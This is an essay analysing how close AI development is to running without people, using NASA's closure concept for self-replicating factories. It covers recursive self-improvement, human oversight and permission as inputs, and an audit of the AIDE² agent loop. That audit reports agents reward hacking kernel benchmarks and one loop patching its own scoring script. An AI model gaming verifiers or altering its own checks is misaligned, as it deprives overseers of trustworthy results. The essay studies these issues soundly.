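# How close AI development is to running without human inputs

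## What closure means for a machine that builds copies of itself

Closure is the degree to which a system itself supplies what is needed to build its successor. The idea comes from engineers who study self-replicating machines, which can build working copies of themselves. For each input a design needs, these engineers ask whether the machine could make it or whether someone would have to keep supplying it. We can ask the same about the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Training a new AI model takes software, data, tests, judgment, computer chips, electricity and money, and AI systems already produce some of these. How close AI development is to running without people depends on which of the others people still have to supply.

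In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay that sorts the company's history into stages. At first people wrote all the code. Then chatbots supplied snippets, then agents (models that act through software tools) edited whole files, and now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage, which the essay dates "20XX?", is "closing the loop", in which agents build and train the next model. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported this as AI soon advancing itself without human involvement. Investors have also taken an interest. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and that OpenAI sponsored a conference on the subject.

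Much of the excitement rests on Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's essay put this share above 80% as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. But the share measures only one input to AI development. NASA engineers ran into the same difficulty in 1980: a factory can make nearly all of its own parts and still fail to copy itself because of the few it can't make.

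### A factory grown from a 100-ton seed

The mathematician John von Neumann, who did the first serious work on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The logic holds, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts. If the parts are elaborate enough, reproduction becomes trivial, since a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, takes up the question of where the parts come from, which von Neumann's picture leaves open.

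NASA was interested in the cost of working in space. In 1979 one of its working groups considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. Ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, but machinery that also made more machinery would need less than 20. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the leaders of the 1980 summer study had quietly decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial. In the third week NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody address it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

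The team designed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed. A seed is what a system receives once, at the start, rather than continually. After landing, five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots strip the surrounding soil and haul it in. A chemical sector extracts the useful elements, a fabrication sector casts and cuts them into parts, and an assembly sector fits the parts into machines, some of which extend the factory itself. A roof of solar cells supplies the power, and a central computer runs the factory. After a year of setup, the factory is a disc 120 meters across. It then makes 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

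If every copy does the same, the number of units doubles every year, reaching 2^(T−1) after T working years, or 512 after ten. If all existing machines help build each new copy, the number grows faster, reaching 12,367 after ten years according to the team's figures.

The team chose a seed mass of a hundred tons partly for convenience. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between earlier estimates for other designs. It was also close to the minimum, since some equipment works poorly when scaled down. The acid-leach plant for processing soil, for example, needed about a ton to work efficiently. The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, and NASA never funded it.

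### Matching inputs to outputs

The method for checking the factory outlasted the factory itself. Freitas and Gilbreath reduce closure to whether a system's output equals or exceeds what the system is made of and what it consumes. The check covers every part of every machine in the factory. If the factory cannot make one of those parts, it cannot fully replicate itself, however many of the others it makes.

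The test for closure has three parts. A system has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of input it needs, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough. Suppose a copy needs a thousand ball bearings within a year. A factory that can't make bearings lacks qualitative closure, and one that can only ever make nine hundred lacks quantitative closure. One that takes three years to make all thousand lacks throughput closure, and the delay holds up the whole copy.

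The procedure for reaching closure runs in cycles:

1. Start from a design and list everything in it, from finished machines down through subassemblies, parts and refined materials to raw minerals.
2. Match each item against what the factory can produce. Ask also whether the factory can transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything on the list.
3. Wherever the answer is no, add a machine that fills the gap.
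4. Put that machine's own parts, materials and power needs on the list, and check those.
5. When the system can make everything, go round again asking whether it makes enough, and then whether it does so in time. If it is too slow, add machines, redesign them or allow a longer replication time.
6. Once every answer is yes, repeat the exercise to remove surplus capacity, which the team called overclosure.

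Step 4 is the difficult one. If the factory can't make bearings, the designer adds a grinding machine, but that machine wears out abrasive wheels, and the wheels need a material that nothing in the factory yet produces. Designers ordinarily start from a known product. Here, as the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* explains, the product is the system itself, and nobody knows exactly what that is until the design is finished. The designer has to guess, check and revise, as in solving a set of equations by successive approximation.

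Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same factory, state that the cycle ends only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one part that the design does not already contain. If that average is r and the design starts with N parts, the first round adds rN new parts, the second adds r²N, and so on. For r below 1, the total settles at N/(1−r). The design doubles in size at r = 0.5, grows tenfold at 0.9, and never stops growing at 1.

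*Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), a NASA memorandum on which the team drew, gives a reason to expect that it does stop. All existing machines consist of a finite number of parts. Making those parts takes a finite number of operations and even fewer machines, because one machine can do several operations. So some finite set of machines can make all the rest. The argument seems right, but a finite set could still be the size of a national economy, and according to the summer study's proceedings, nobody knew the smallest size at which a machine economy could sustain itself.

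The team planned to reach closure in phases. First, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished subassemblies, and the copy must then build another copy, a step the team called the fertility test. Later, the robot gets only metal bars and sheets, and must also build the machines that turn them into parts. In the final phase, it gets ore and soil. Each phase provides less outside help, and the team expected each to be harder than the last.

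### Partial closure and vitamins

The list of inputs includes energy and information as well as objects. Freitas and Merkle set out three requirements for closure in any system. Matter closure means the system can handle materials in every way its own construction demands. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form. Information closure means it can command and control the whole process.

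For each, they give an existing example. Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and sent out finished cars, and American industry as a whole makes all of its own machinery. For information closure, they point to computer viruses, which copy themselves without anyone directing them. This example is weaker than it looks, because a virus runs on a computer that somebody else built and powers, and descriptions of such replicators often take less than a million bits, whereas the summer study estimated about 272 billion for the lunar seed.

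Most real designs have only partial closure, meaning that they make most of their inputs but fail if a vital one stops coming from outside. Engineers call the missing pieces "vitamin parts", after the human body, which makes nearly everything it needs but, unlike most vertebrates, cannot make vitamin C. The broader term "vitamin input" covers anything, often small and not necessarily physical, that a system cannot make and must keep receiving. If people on Earth supervise the lunar factory by remote control, their supervision is a vitamin input, just as an imported bearing would be, and the factory has only partial information closure.

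Studies from around 1980 put attainable closure at 90 to 96%. The NASA proceedings give that range for particular production jobs in space that involved no replication, though *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) describes it as NASA's assumption for a self-replicating system. Marinko's main objection, that the few percent a machine couldn't make itself are the hardest items to make, still holds. They include semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors, and even wire insulation, which on Earth is nearly always a polymer that depends on a petrochemical industry.

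The lunar team's own calculation points the same way. For each chemical element n they worked out an extraction ratio, the kilograms of lunar soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

Here O_n is the element's share of the finished factory, I_n its share of the soil, and E_n the efficiency of extraction. A factory that processes R kilograms of soil gets enough of every element whose R_n is at most R, and a fraction R/R_n of what it needs of the others. Adding up these amounts gives total closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for the lunar design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 for a factory with the 84-element composition of American industry. But in every case the team tried, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough to pass 90%. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it may well be cheaper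 to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest.

The engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, gave the example of a system for making solar cells on the Moon. At 96% closure, only 4 of every 100 tons have to come from Earth, which cuts the mass launched by a factor of 25. In general, the factor is 1/(1−c), where c is the closure by mass. It is 10 at 90% closure and 100 at 99%, so each additional percentage point cuts the remaining shipments by a larger proportion.

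That factor of 25 counts only mass, and a comment on the LessWrong post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* notes that vitamins are worth far more per kilogram than steel. Even a system with a high closure percentage eventually needs more deliveries. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes robots built 95 to 99% from asteroid material, and a stock of vitamins sufficient for 3,000 of them. While the stock lasts, the system behaves as though it were fully closed, so a large stock can hide a missing input for a long time. When the stock runs out, the robots can build no more tools.

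Percentages also mislead when closure requires several stages. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, makes about half of them. The Foresight Institute counts it as about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because making the parts is only half the job and a person still has to assemble them.

Microchips came first on everyone's list of vitamins, which Friedman explained by how much the equipment weighs compared with the product. It takes many tons of machinery to make a few ounces of chips, a ratio that Freitas and Merkle put at around 35,000 to 1. The chips are easy to ship, but including the machinery would make the seed much larger, and every piece of that machinery would then need equipment to make it. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a similar compromise, in which the probe carries its circuitry and electrical parts from Earth and builds much of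 the rest. Chips are also a vitamin for AI development, though it needs warehouses full of them. The ranking depends on the technology, however. Freitas and Merkle estimate a ratio of only about 50 to 1 for a hypothetical manipulator arm that would build things atom by atom.

Engineers still disagree about whether a space factory could do without vitamins, the parts it cannot make itself. In *Are self-replicating machines feasible*, Alex Ellery calls near-100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue, and he counts all the tools that make the parts as parts too. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that lunar minerals and some asteroid material would allow full physical closure. Marinko wants to see the process worked out step by step, including the furnace linings, and knows of no study that has done this. There is also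 a safety case for stopping short of full closure. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) points out that a replicator that depends on something it cannot make is safer than one without that limit.

### Closed, but not isolated

A fully closed system can take in energy and materials from its surroundings, as long as it gathers and manages them itself. A fully closed lunar factory, for example, would still take in sunlight and soil, but nobody would have to send them. An old objection to full closure is that a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings cannot build copies of itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. Freitas and Gilbreath accept that this is true, but full closure doesn't require that kind of isolation. By the same reasoning, a fully closed AI industry could use as much electricity as it liked, as long as it arranged the supply.

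A harder question is whether a system that relies on people can count as fully closed. Friedman thought existing industry showed that full closure is possible, because the factories of the United States, taken together, can plainly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Critics reply that this economy includes people and would soon cease to exist if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle answer that if medicine abolished aging, a population without children could run the factories indefinitely. They also argue that a system that produces all of its own structure deserves to be called self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

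The answer about aging does not help much, because the factories would depend on an ageless workforce exactly as they did on the old one. The point about structure is better, and it does establish that matter and energy closure are possible. But it leaves control out of the definition, and control is what people supply. The American economy therefore proves that machines *and people* can together make everything they need, but not that machines could do it alone. The summer study's proceedings do not treat this as a problem and remark that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". The distinction matters a great deal for AI development, which has long been a closed loop if the researchers are counted as part of the system.

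### How a frontier model is made

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and AI R&D is the research and engineering behind new models. To develop a frontier model, researchers first test ideas in small experiments on cheap models, then decide how to arrange the network, how large to make it, and which data to use in what proportions. Engineers write the software that will spread training over many thousands of chips.

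Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. The training software gives it some text, the model predicts what follows, and the software adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. This stage can take months and a vast amount of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models.

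A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Labs usually train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a proof checker, another model or a person. Reinforcement learning requires many tasks, each with a verifier that the model can't easily fool.

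Labs evaluate the model once it is finished, though they also test it during development. Staff and automated systems measure its abilities, compare it with its predecessor, and look for dangerous skills and bad behavior. If the results are poor, the lab may train it further. The company's leaders then decide whether to release it. If they approve, engineers place the model in a scaffold (the code, tools and instructions that let it work as an agent), run it on the company's servers and watch how it behaves in use.

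AI development forms a loop when a lab uses its current model to help build the next one. The model writes training code, produces practice problems and grades answers, so it is both the lab's product and part of its machinery, like the robots in the lunar factory. In Freitas and Merkle's terms, chips and buildings belong to matter closure and electricity to energy closure. Nearly everything AI now contributes to its own development falls under information closure.

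### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI developing its own successor, which is then better at developing the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable ones. The word "self" causes confusion, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it means only that AI improves AI. The improvement can happen across a whole lab, with many models and people, without any single program rewriting its own code.

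As with the human-run economy, papers on AI self-improvement differ on how to treat the work people still do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as an entire R&D system that can include human researchers, so closure can be high while people do a great deal of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a process with limited human direction, and requires anyone claiming it to specify how much people still do, and where. Chen and colleagues grade the loop by whether a person reviews every change, audits the results of an automatic check, or plays no part in checking. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the middle grade, and they improve a system against a fixed standard that the system cannot alter.

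The lunar factory and AI development both need some standard for checking what they produce. A copy can be checked against the original. A successor that is meant to be *better* has no original to match, so some verifier has to decide whether it is better. Von Neumann said little about whether a line of machines could improve from one generation to the next. The NASA team allowed for improved factories, but the improvements would come from people on Earth, "by remote design and control". The lunar factory could have kept copying itself without these improvements. A frontier lab has no use for a copy of the model it already has, so whoever or whatever devises and checks the improvements is an input, along with the chips and the power.

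## Drawing the boundary and grading each input

AI development has no obvious boundary, unlike the lunar factory, where everything the rocket landed and everything that grew out of it belonged to the system. A model runs inside software that engineers wrote, on chips that one company designed and another made, in a lab that spends its investors' money. Anyone auditing AI development therefore has to decide what counts as part of the system and what counts as an outside input before listing the inputs and asking which ones people still have to supply.

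### Four boundaries

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what, precisely, the "self" in self-improvement is. There are at least four reasonable answers.

The smallest boundary contains only a model and its scaffold. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, and keeps the changes that raise its score on a test, improves itself about as literally as software can. The next boundary contains a lab's software work, which is everything that staff and agents do at a computer to produce the next model. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, uses roughly this boundary. It describes full automation as the point where the process needs no human intervention, and reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

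A third boundary adds the design and manufacture of chips, so that better AI could speed up the making of the hardware that trains better AI. The fourth takes in the whole economy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a careers charity, thinks on this scale: it describes three feedback loops by which AI workers could transform the world, and the loop through better algorithms is only the first. (It assumes that AI capabilities will keep advancing, and asks what would follow.)

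| Boundary | Work inside it that people still do | What comes in from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its scaffold | None, in the narrowest experiments | The test, the practice tasks, the servers and usually the model itself |
| A lab's software work | Setting priorities, judging results, approving large training runs | Chips, electricity, money, data from the rest of the world |
| That work plus chip design and manufacture | All of that, and much of the work in factories and on building sites | Raw materials, electricity, money |
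| The whole economy | All of that, and most other physical work, finance and government | Sunlight, ore and the rest of nature |

As the boundary widens, fewer inputs cross it, but people do a larger share of the work inside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's software work consists of 100 tasks and agents do 90 of them unaided. Closure, counted by tasks, is 90%. Now add 300 tasks in chip design and manufacture, of which machines do 30 unaided. Closure falls to 120 out of 400, or 30%, although no AI system has got any worse, and chips no longer have to come from outside. A closure figure is close to meaningless without a stated boundary, and it also needs a list of what must still be delivered from outside.

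Whether people count as part of the system matters as much as the system's size. Friedman's American economy was fully closed only because its workers counted as part of it. To learn anything about AI running without people, an auditor has to count people as outside the system at all four boundaries, even when they work in the middle of it.

Salvaggio objects that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training on tasks whose answers software can check, which doesn't show that models are improving in the other ways they would need to improve themselves. He adds that agents are many copies of the same trained model. If they relied on their own output and couldn't change direction, they could create a feedback loop, like a microphone held too close to its speaker. He cites an experiment in which agents handled the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished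 papers but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed.

This objection is strongest at the smallest boundary, where one model works against one fixed test. It applies less to a whole lab, because each training run returns a measurement that no model wrote, so information from the world keeps coming in, as soil did for the lunar factory. But Salvaggio also writes that "something has to generate a signal, and something has to change that signal", and a larger boundary doesn't by itself meet the second requirement. Somebody has to notice that a test has stopped being useful and replace it. That job should be listed as a separate input, because an AI system can be very good at passing tests and still depend on people to do it.

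### The list of inputs

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the closest thing AI development has to the lunar factory's parts list. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote it at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. O\*NET is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. It is too coarse to list the tasks in AI development. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

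Epoch AI's replacement divides a frontier lab's research work into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a short reference entry from a technology research institute, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each has its own inputs and outputs. The input to "Run", for instance, might be a benchmark (a standard test of ability) with all its supporting software, and the output a set of final results. "Run" is divided into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service reliable for users. Each part contains individual tasks, which for monitoring include watching a training run, catching a problem as it emerges and getting the run back to a healthy state.

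The researchers considered sorting everything by stage of model development instead, such as pretraining and the training that follows it, but decided against it. One reason was that a task like writing code for experiments would appear in every stage.

They split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. This is a good rule for a closure audit too. If agents do nearly all of a task called "scale up a training method" but a person decides whether the method deserves scaling up, that decision is a vitamin input. If the task weren't split, it would look almost fully automated and the audit would miss the human decision.

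The taxonomy covers a research workflow, but a lab also needs things that no research workflow produces. The list includes keeping a cluster of chips working, but not making the chips, generating the electricity or raising the money. It also leaves out authority, since an agent might choose the right experiment every time and still have no right to spend a hundred million dollars on it. Because the list consists of tasks, it also omits what people outside the lab supply without thinking of it as AI research, such as the text they write and the ways they use a product. A full audit has to add data, hardware, power, construction, money and permission.

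Epoch AI also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human workflows would miss. An auditor can only address this weakness by continuing to revise the list, as the lunar factory's designers did.

### Three questions

The NASA engineers asked whether the factory could make each part. The equivalent questions for AI development are whether an AI system could supply each input, whether one does so now in ordinary work, and whether the people in charge would allow it to.

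Ability, practice and permission require different kinds of evidence. Experiments and benchmarks help assess ability. Evidence of practice comes only from records inside the labs, which outsiders rarely see, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a measure of how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI. Permission depends on company rules, laws and the stated intentions of those who make them.

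Permission is an easy input to overlook because nobody inside the lunar factory could refuse it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a call by scientists from several countries to prohibit AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval. Some AI developers say something similar. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because of uncertainty about alignment, meaning whether models will act as their developers intend. If Anthropic holds to this, people there will keep providing oversight even after a model could do it.

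A person may still do a step in AI development because the lab's AI can't do it or because the lab forbids the AI from doing it. Removing the first kind of human input requires research, and nobody knows how long that will take, but a board could remove the second in an afternoon by lifting the ban. An audit that records only "a person does this" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Seeds, supplies and the removal test

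Inputs that people provide once, at the start, are a seed, and their human origin does not by itself count against closure. Engineers on Earth would have built all of the lunar factory's first 100 tons, and the factory could still have been fully closed afterwards. For an AI lab, the seed includes the existing scientific literature, the code its staff have already written and the text already collected from the web, as long as the lab can reuse them for each successor.

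AI development needs a continuing supply of electricity and of judgment of new results. It also needs a continuing supply of new practice tasks if each model masters the old ones. Chips are an intermediate case. A lab can use the ones it has for years, but they eventually fail, and each new model has usually needed more of them than the last.

A removal test helps with such cases. The test is to ask what would fail, and how soon, if everyone who supplies a given input stopped tomorrow and no other person took over.

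If workers in chip factories stopped, the training run in progress would finish, but a larger one planned for the following year would run short of chips. If the people who choose research projects stopped, agents could work through the remaining queue. After that they would have to come up with their own projects, and the test is whether those would be any good. If executives stopped approving budgets, the machines would keep working, but the next big run would not start.

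The answers correspond to the three kinds of closure. If the successor never appears, the system lacks qualitative closure for that input. If it appears in a smaller or weaker form because there isn't enough of something, the system lacks quantitative closure. If it appears in full but two years late, the system lacks only throughput closure, and the people were supplying speed. If nothing changes, the input was never a requirement.

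Nobody is going to run this test on a whole lab, so the answers are mostly estimates. Teams do run smaller versions, such as leaving agents working over a holiday, but the results are easy to misread. The agents may be relying on a week's worth of instructions, which is a stock that runs out, like the asteroid robots' supply of vitamins. Removing one group of people at a time can also mislead. If two teams of reviewers would catch the same faults, removing either one alone has no effect, and someone might wrongly conclude that the lab needs neither.

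Evaluation is the hardest input to test this way because, unlike a power failure, its failure can go unnoticed. If people stop checking a model's results, the scores may keep rising because nobody is there to spot the false ones. For evaluation, "how soon" can therefore mean either when the work goes wrong or when somebody finds out.

### Grades for doing and grades for checking

"A person is involved" covers everything from doing the whole job to glancing at it afterwards. Epoch AI therefore gives each task an automation level from 0 to 5, with these definitions:

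| Level | AI's part in the task | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Not used, AI adds nothing" | All of it |
| 1 | "Marginal, occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups" | The same people work in the same way as before |
| 2 | "Assists, with meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3 | "Collaborates, with AI doing large chunks under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
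| 4 | "Leads, completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | "Autonomous, end to end" | "little or no human involvement" |

The researchers estimated the ratings for current AI systems themselves and call the exercise quite subjective. The scale also doesn't separate what AIs are able to automate from what they automate in practice, since "how much current AIs automate a task" could refer to either.

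Some steps between levels matter much more for closure than others. Going from level 1 to level 4 might save a researcher most of a working week, but at level 4 the task still stops if the researcher leaves. Only level 5 can remove that dependence, and even there "little or no" involvement might include a small amount that the task can't proceed without. Averages can hide the remaining dependence. If 59 of 60 tasks were at level 5 and one was at level 4, the average would be 4.98, but the loop would still need a person.

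The levels describe who does the work, whereas Chen and colleagues grade who confirms that a change is an improvement. Their survey sorts papers along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behavior in use, its trained weights, its verifier or the research process itself. The second is how closed the loop is, in three grades: human in the loop (a person reviews each change), human on the loop (people audit the results of an automatic check and control deployment) and closed.

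The same lab can get different ratings on the two scales. Agents might write code at level 5 while people audit the output, which leaves a human on the loop.

Crossing the axes gives a grid of twelve cells. Of the 1,250 papers, 393 deal with behavior in use, 340 with training, 318 with verifiers and 139 with automated research; the other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Every cell in the closed row has few papers. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential cell in that row to be the one for a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody reviewing the result.

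More closure has not always improved performance. Early systems often had a model criticize and revise its own reasoning without outside feedback. Researchers then found that models working this way largely could not correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Almost every newer system in the survey bases its criticism on an external check, such as running the code. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

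They also point out that both axes of their grid take the objective as given, so neither shows whether the standard in force is still the right one. Judging that is part of the job Salvaggio's objection describes, changing the signal. A loop could earn the top grade for closure while people kept doing that job outside it. The survey also covers little of what happens inside frontier labs, because it depends on what they publish.

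### Where grades go wrong

Some tasks exist only because people do the work. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes the main findings. Researchers need memos because they cannot read all of one another's notes, but AI systems may have other ways to share what they know. If agents write poor memos, the task gets a low grade, but an auditor who treats that grade as an obstacle is mistaking a human habit for a requirement. The auditor can catch this mistake with the removal test, by stopping the memos, giving the agents another way to share findings, and checking whether the next model is worse.

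The opposite mistake, treating a needed input as dispensable, is more dangerous. For example, a reviewer might approve 199 of every 200 changes. The review would look like a formality, and a lab could drop it for most of the year without noticing. But if the one rejected change would have ruined a training run, the lab needs the reviewer. A week-long removal test would probably not include such a change.

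Demonstrations raise a different problem, because they are an unreliable guide to what labs do in practice. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of 45 self-improving AI systems, 31 of which improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 relied on something more open, like a reward from a simulated environment. The census rightly counts only cases where researchers closed a loop and measured the result, and leaves aside claims about what else the system might do. Such a result shows that a method can work on that target, but it is little evidence of whether any lab relies on the method every day. Demonstrations can also understate current practice, because a lab may be using methods it has never published.

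People also mistake rules that require human input for an inability of AI to work without it, and vice versa. A lab's requirement that a person approve every release is not evidence that a model would judge releases badly. A company may also describe its staff's role as a safeguard when its agents couldn't yet manage without them, in which case it hasn't given up any automation by keeping the safeguard.

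Another mistake is to change the boundary partway through an argument. For example, an agent improving its own scaffold overnight with nobody watching does not show that AI can build its successor. That experiment covers only a model and its scaffold, and the agent was given the test, the practice tasks and the model itself. Building a successor involves at least a lab's software work, and within that wider boundary the system has to produce all three.

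## A small audit: agents that rewrite their own code

A frontier lab is too large and too secretive for an outsider to list everything that goes into its next model. Some self-improving systems are small enough that an outsider can list every input, including Weco AI's AIDE². In 2026, one AIDE² agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code without human intervention. AIDE² has the smallest of the four boundaries, a model and its scaffold, and only the scaffold changed.

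### Eight days of rewrites

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE² as two nested loops. An inner agent does research: given some code and a way of scoring it, the agent writes new versions until it has spent a fixed sum of money. An outer agent has the job of improving the inner agent's code. Each round has five steps:

1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one so far.
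2. The rewritten agent works through a set of AI research tasks, which involve training models, designing algorithms for hard optimization problems and improving scaffolds. A public score guides its search on each task.
3. When the money for a task runs out, the agent submits one solution of its choice.
4. Software scores the solutions on held-out data that the agent never sees, and averages these private scores into a grade.
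5. If the grade beats the best so far, the next round edits the rewritten agent. Otherwise the old one stays.

The inner agent began as a simplified version of Weco's earlier research agent. It always worked on its highest-scoring attempt and pasted the whole search history into its prompts when drafting or improving a solution.

In the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven passed, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none of the last 14 did. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, two and four rewrites passed.

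The final agent searches differently from the original. It maintains solutions in five styles, from conservative to aggressive, and every five steps it tries its best solution in another style. It also gives the model a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, this made prompts about 7 times smaller on one benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others, so the same budget allowed more attempts. When the researchers replayed a new rule meant to guard against lucky scores, it never changed which solution the agent picked.

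A rewrite replaces its predecessor after a single higher grade, so luck could account for some of the seven. To check, the researchers ran the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Each row below uses its benchmark's own units, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Weco's human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
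| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent's improvement over the starting agent is real, since it shows up on all four tests. Its advantage over the human-tuned agent is less consistent. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical error. Its lead on ALE-Bench is much larger than the error, but the human-tuned agent did no better than the starting agent there. The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the selection tasks involved forecasting or physics. It comes from a single task, though all three of the final agent's attempts arrived at the same kind of solution.

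Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post from July, presented the result as eight days of self-improvement beating two years of expert tuning. It left out that the outer agent, which did the rewriting, was the human-tuned agent, so the self-improvement started from those two years of work.

The researchers also looked for reward hacking, raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then tested it in a real training program. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in the training program. The starting agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the human-tuned agent in 39% and the final agent in 32%.

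This improvement is encouraging because no grade had rewarded it. But 39% and 32% of 38 cases are about 15 and 12, so the difference is about three cases. The measure also can't distinguish a trick from an honest attempt that failed to carry over.

The loop altered its own verifier for one task. That task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. But some of the gain on that task may have come from the patch rather than from better research.

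### What people supplied

Nobody intervened during the run, but people had chosen almost everything it depended on. For each input, the table lists the answers to the three questions about ability, practice and permission.

| Input | Could AI supply it? | Did AI supply it in this run? | Did the design permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | The run is no evidence either way, since it trained no model | No, Anthropic and Google made them | No, both models stayed fixed |
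| Starting code | Probably, for the outer agent: a later test put a discovered agent in that role | No, Weco's staff developed it | The loop could rewrite the inner agent but not the outer one |
| Tasks | Perhaps, since models already write some training tasks | No | No |
| Hidden tests | Perhaps, but an agent might write tests that suit it | No, apart from the one repair | No, deliberately |
| Budget | AI could divide up the money, but nothing here shows it raising any | No | No, deliberately |
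| Rules for accepting and stopping | Yes, they amount to a few lines of code | Software applied them, but people chose them | No |

The base models were Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one. The stopping rule was a fixed number of rounds.

The two deliberate refusals improved the experiment. The fixed budget kept an agent from raising its grade by spending more. The hidden tests helped even more. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent so far on the *public* score. A loop that relied on the public score could have accepted them, which makes the hidden tests a vitamin input.

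If everyone at Weco had left on the first morning, the run would still have finished normally, because people had supplied everything it needed for the week in advance. A longer run would have continued on the same tasks, probably with diminishing gains, until somebody supplied new tasks or a stronger model. Using the result also takes human work, because the discovered agents are complicated and the researchers can't say which parts matter.

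### Three other loops

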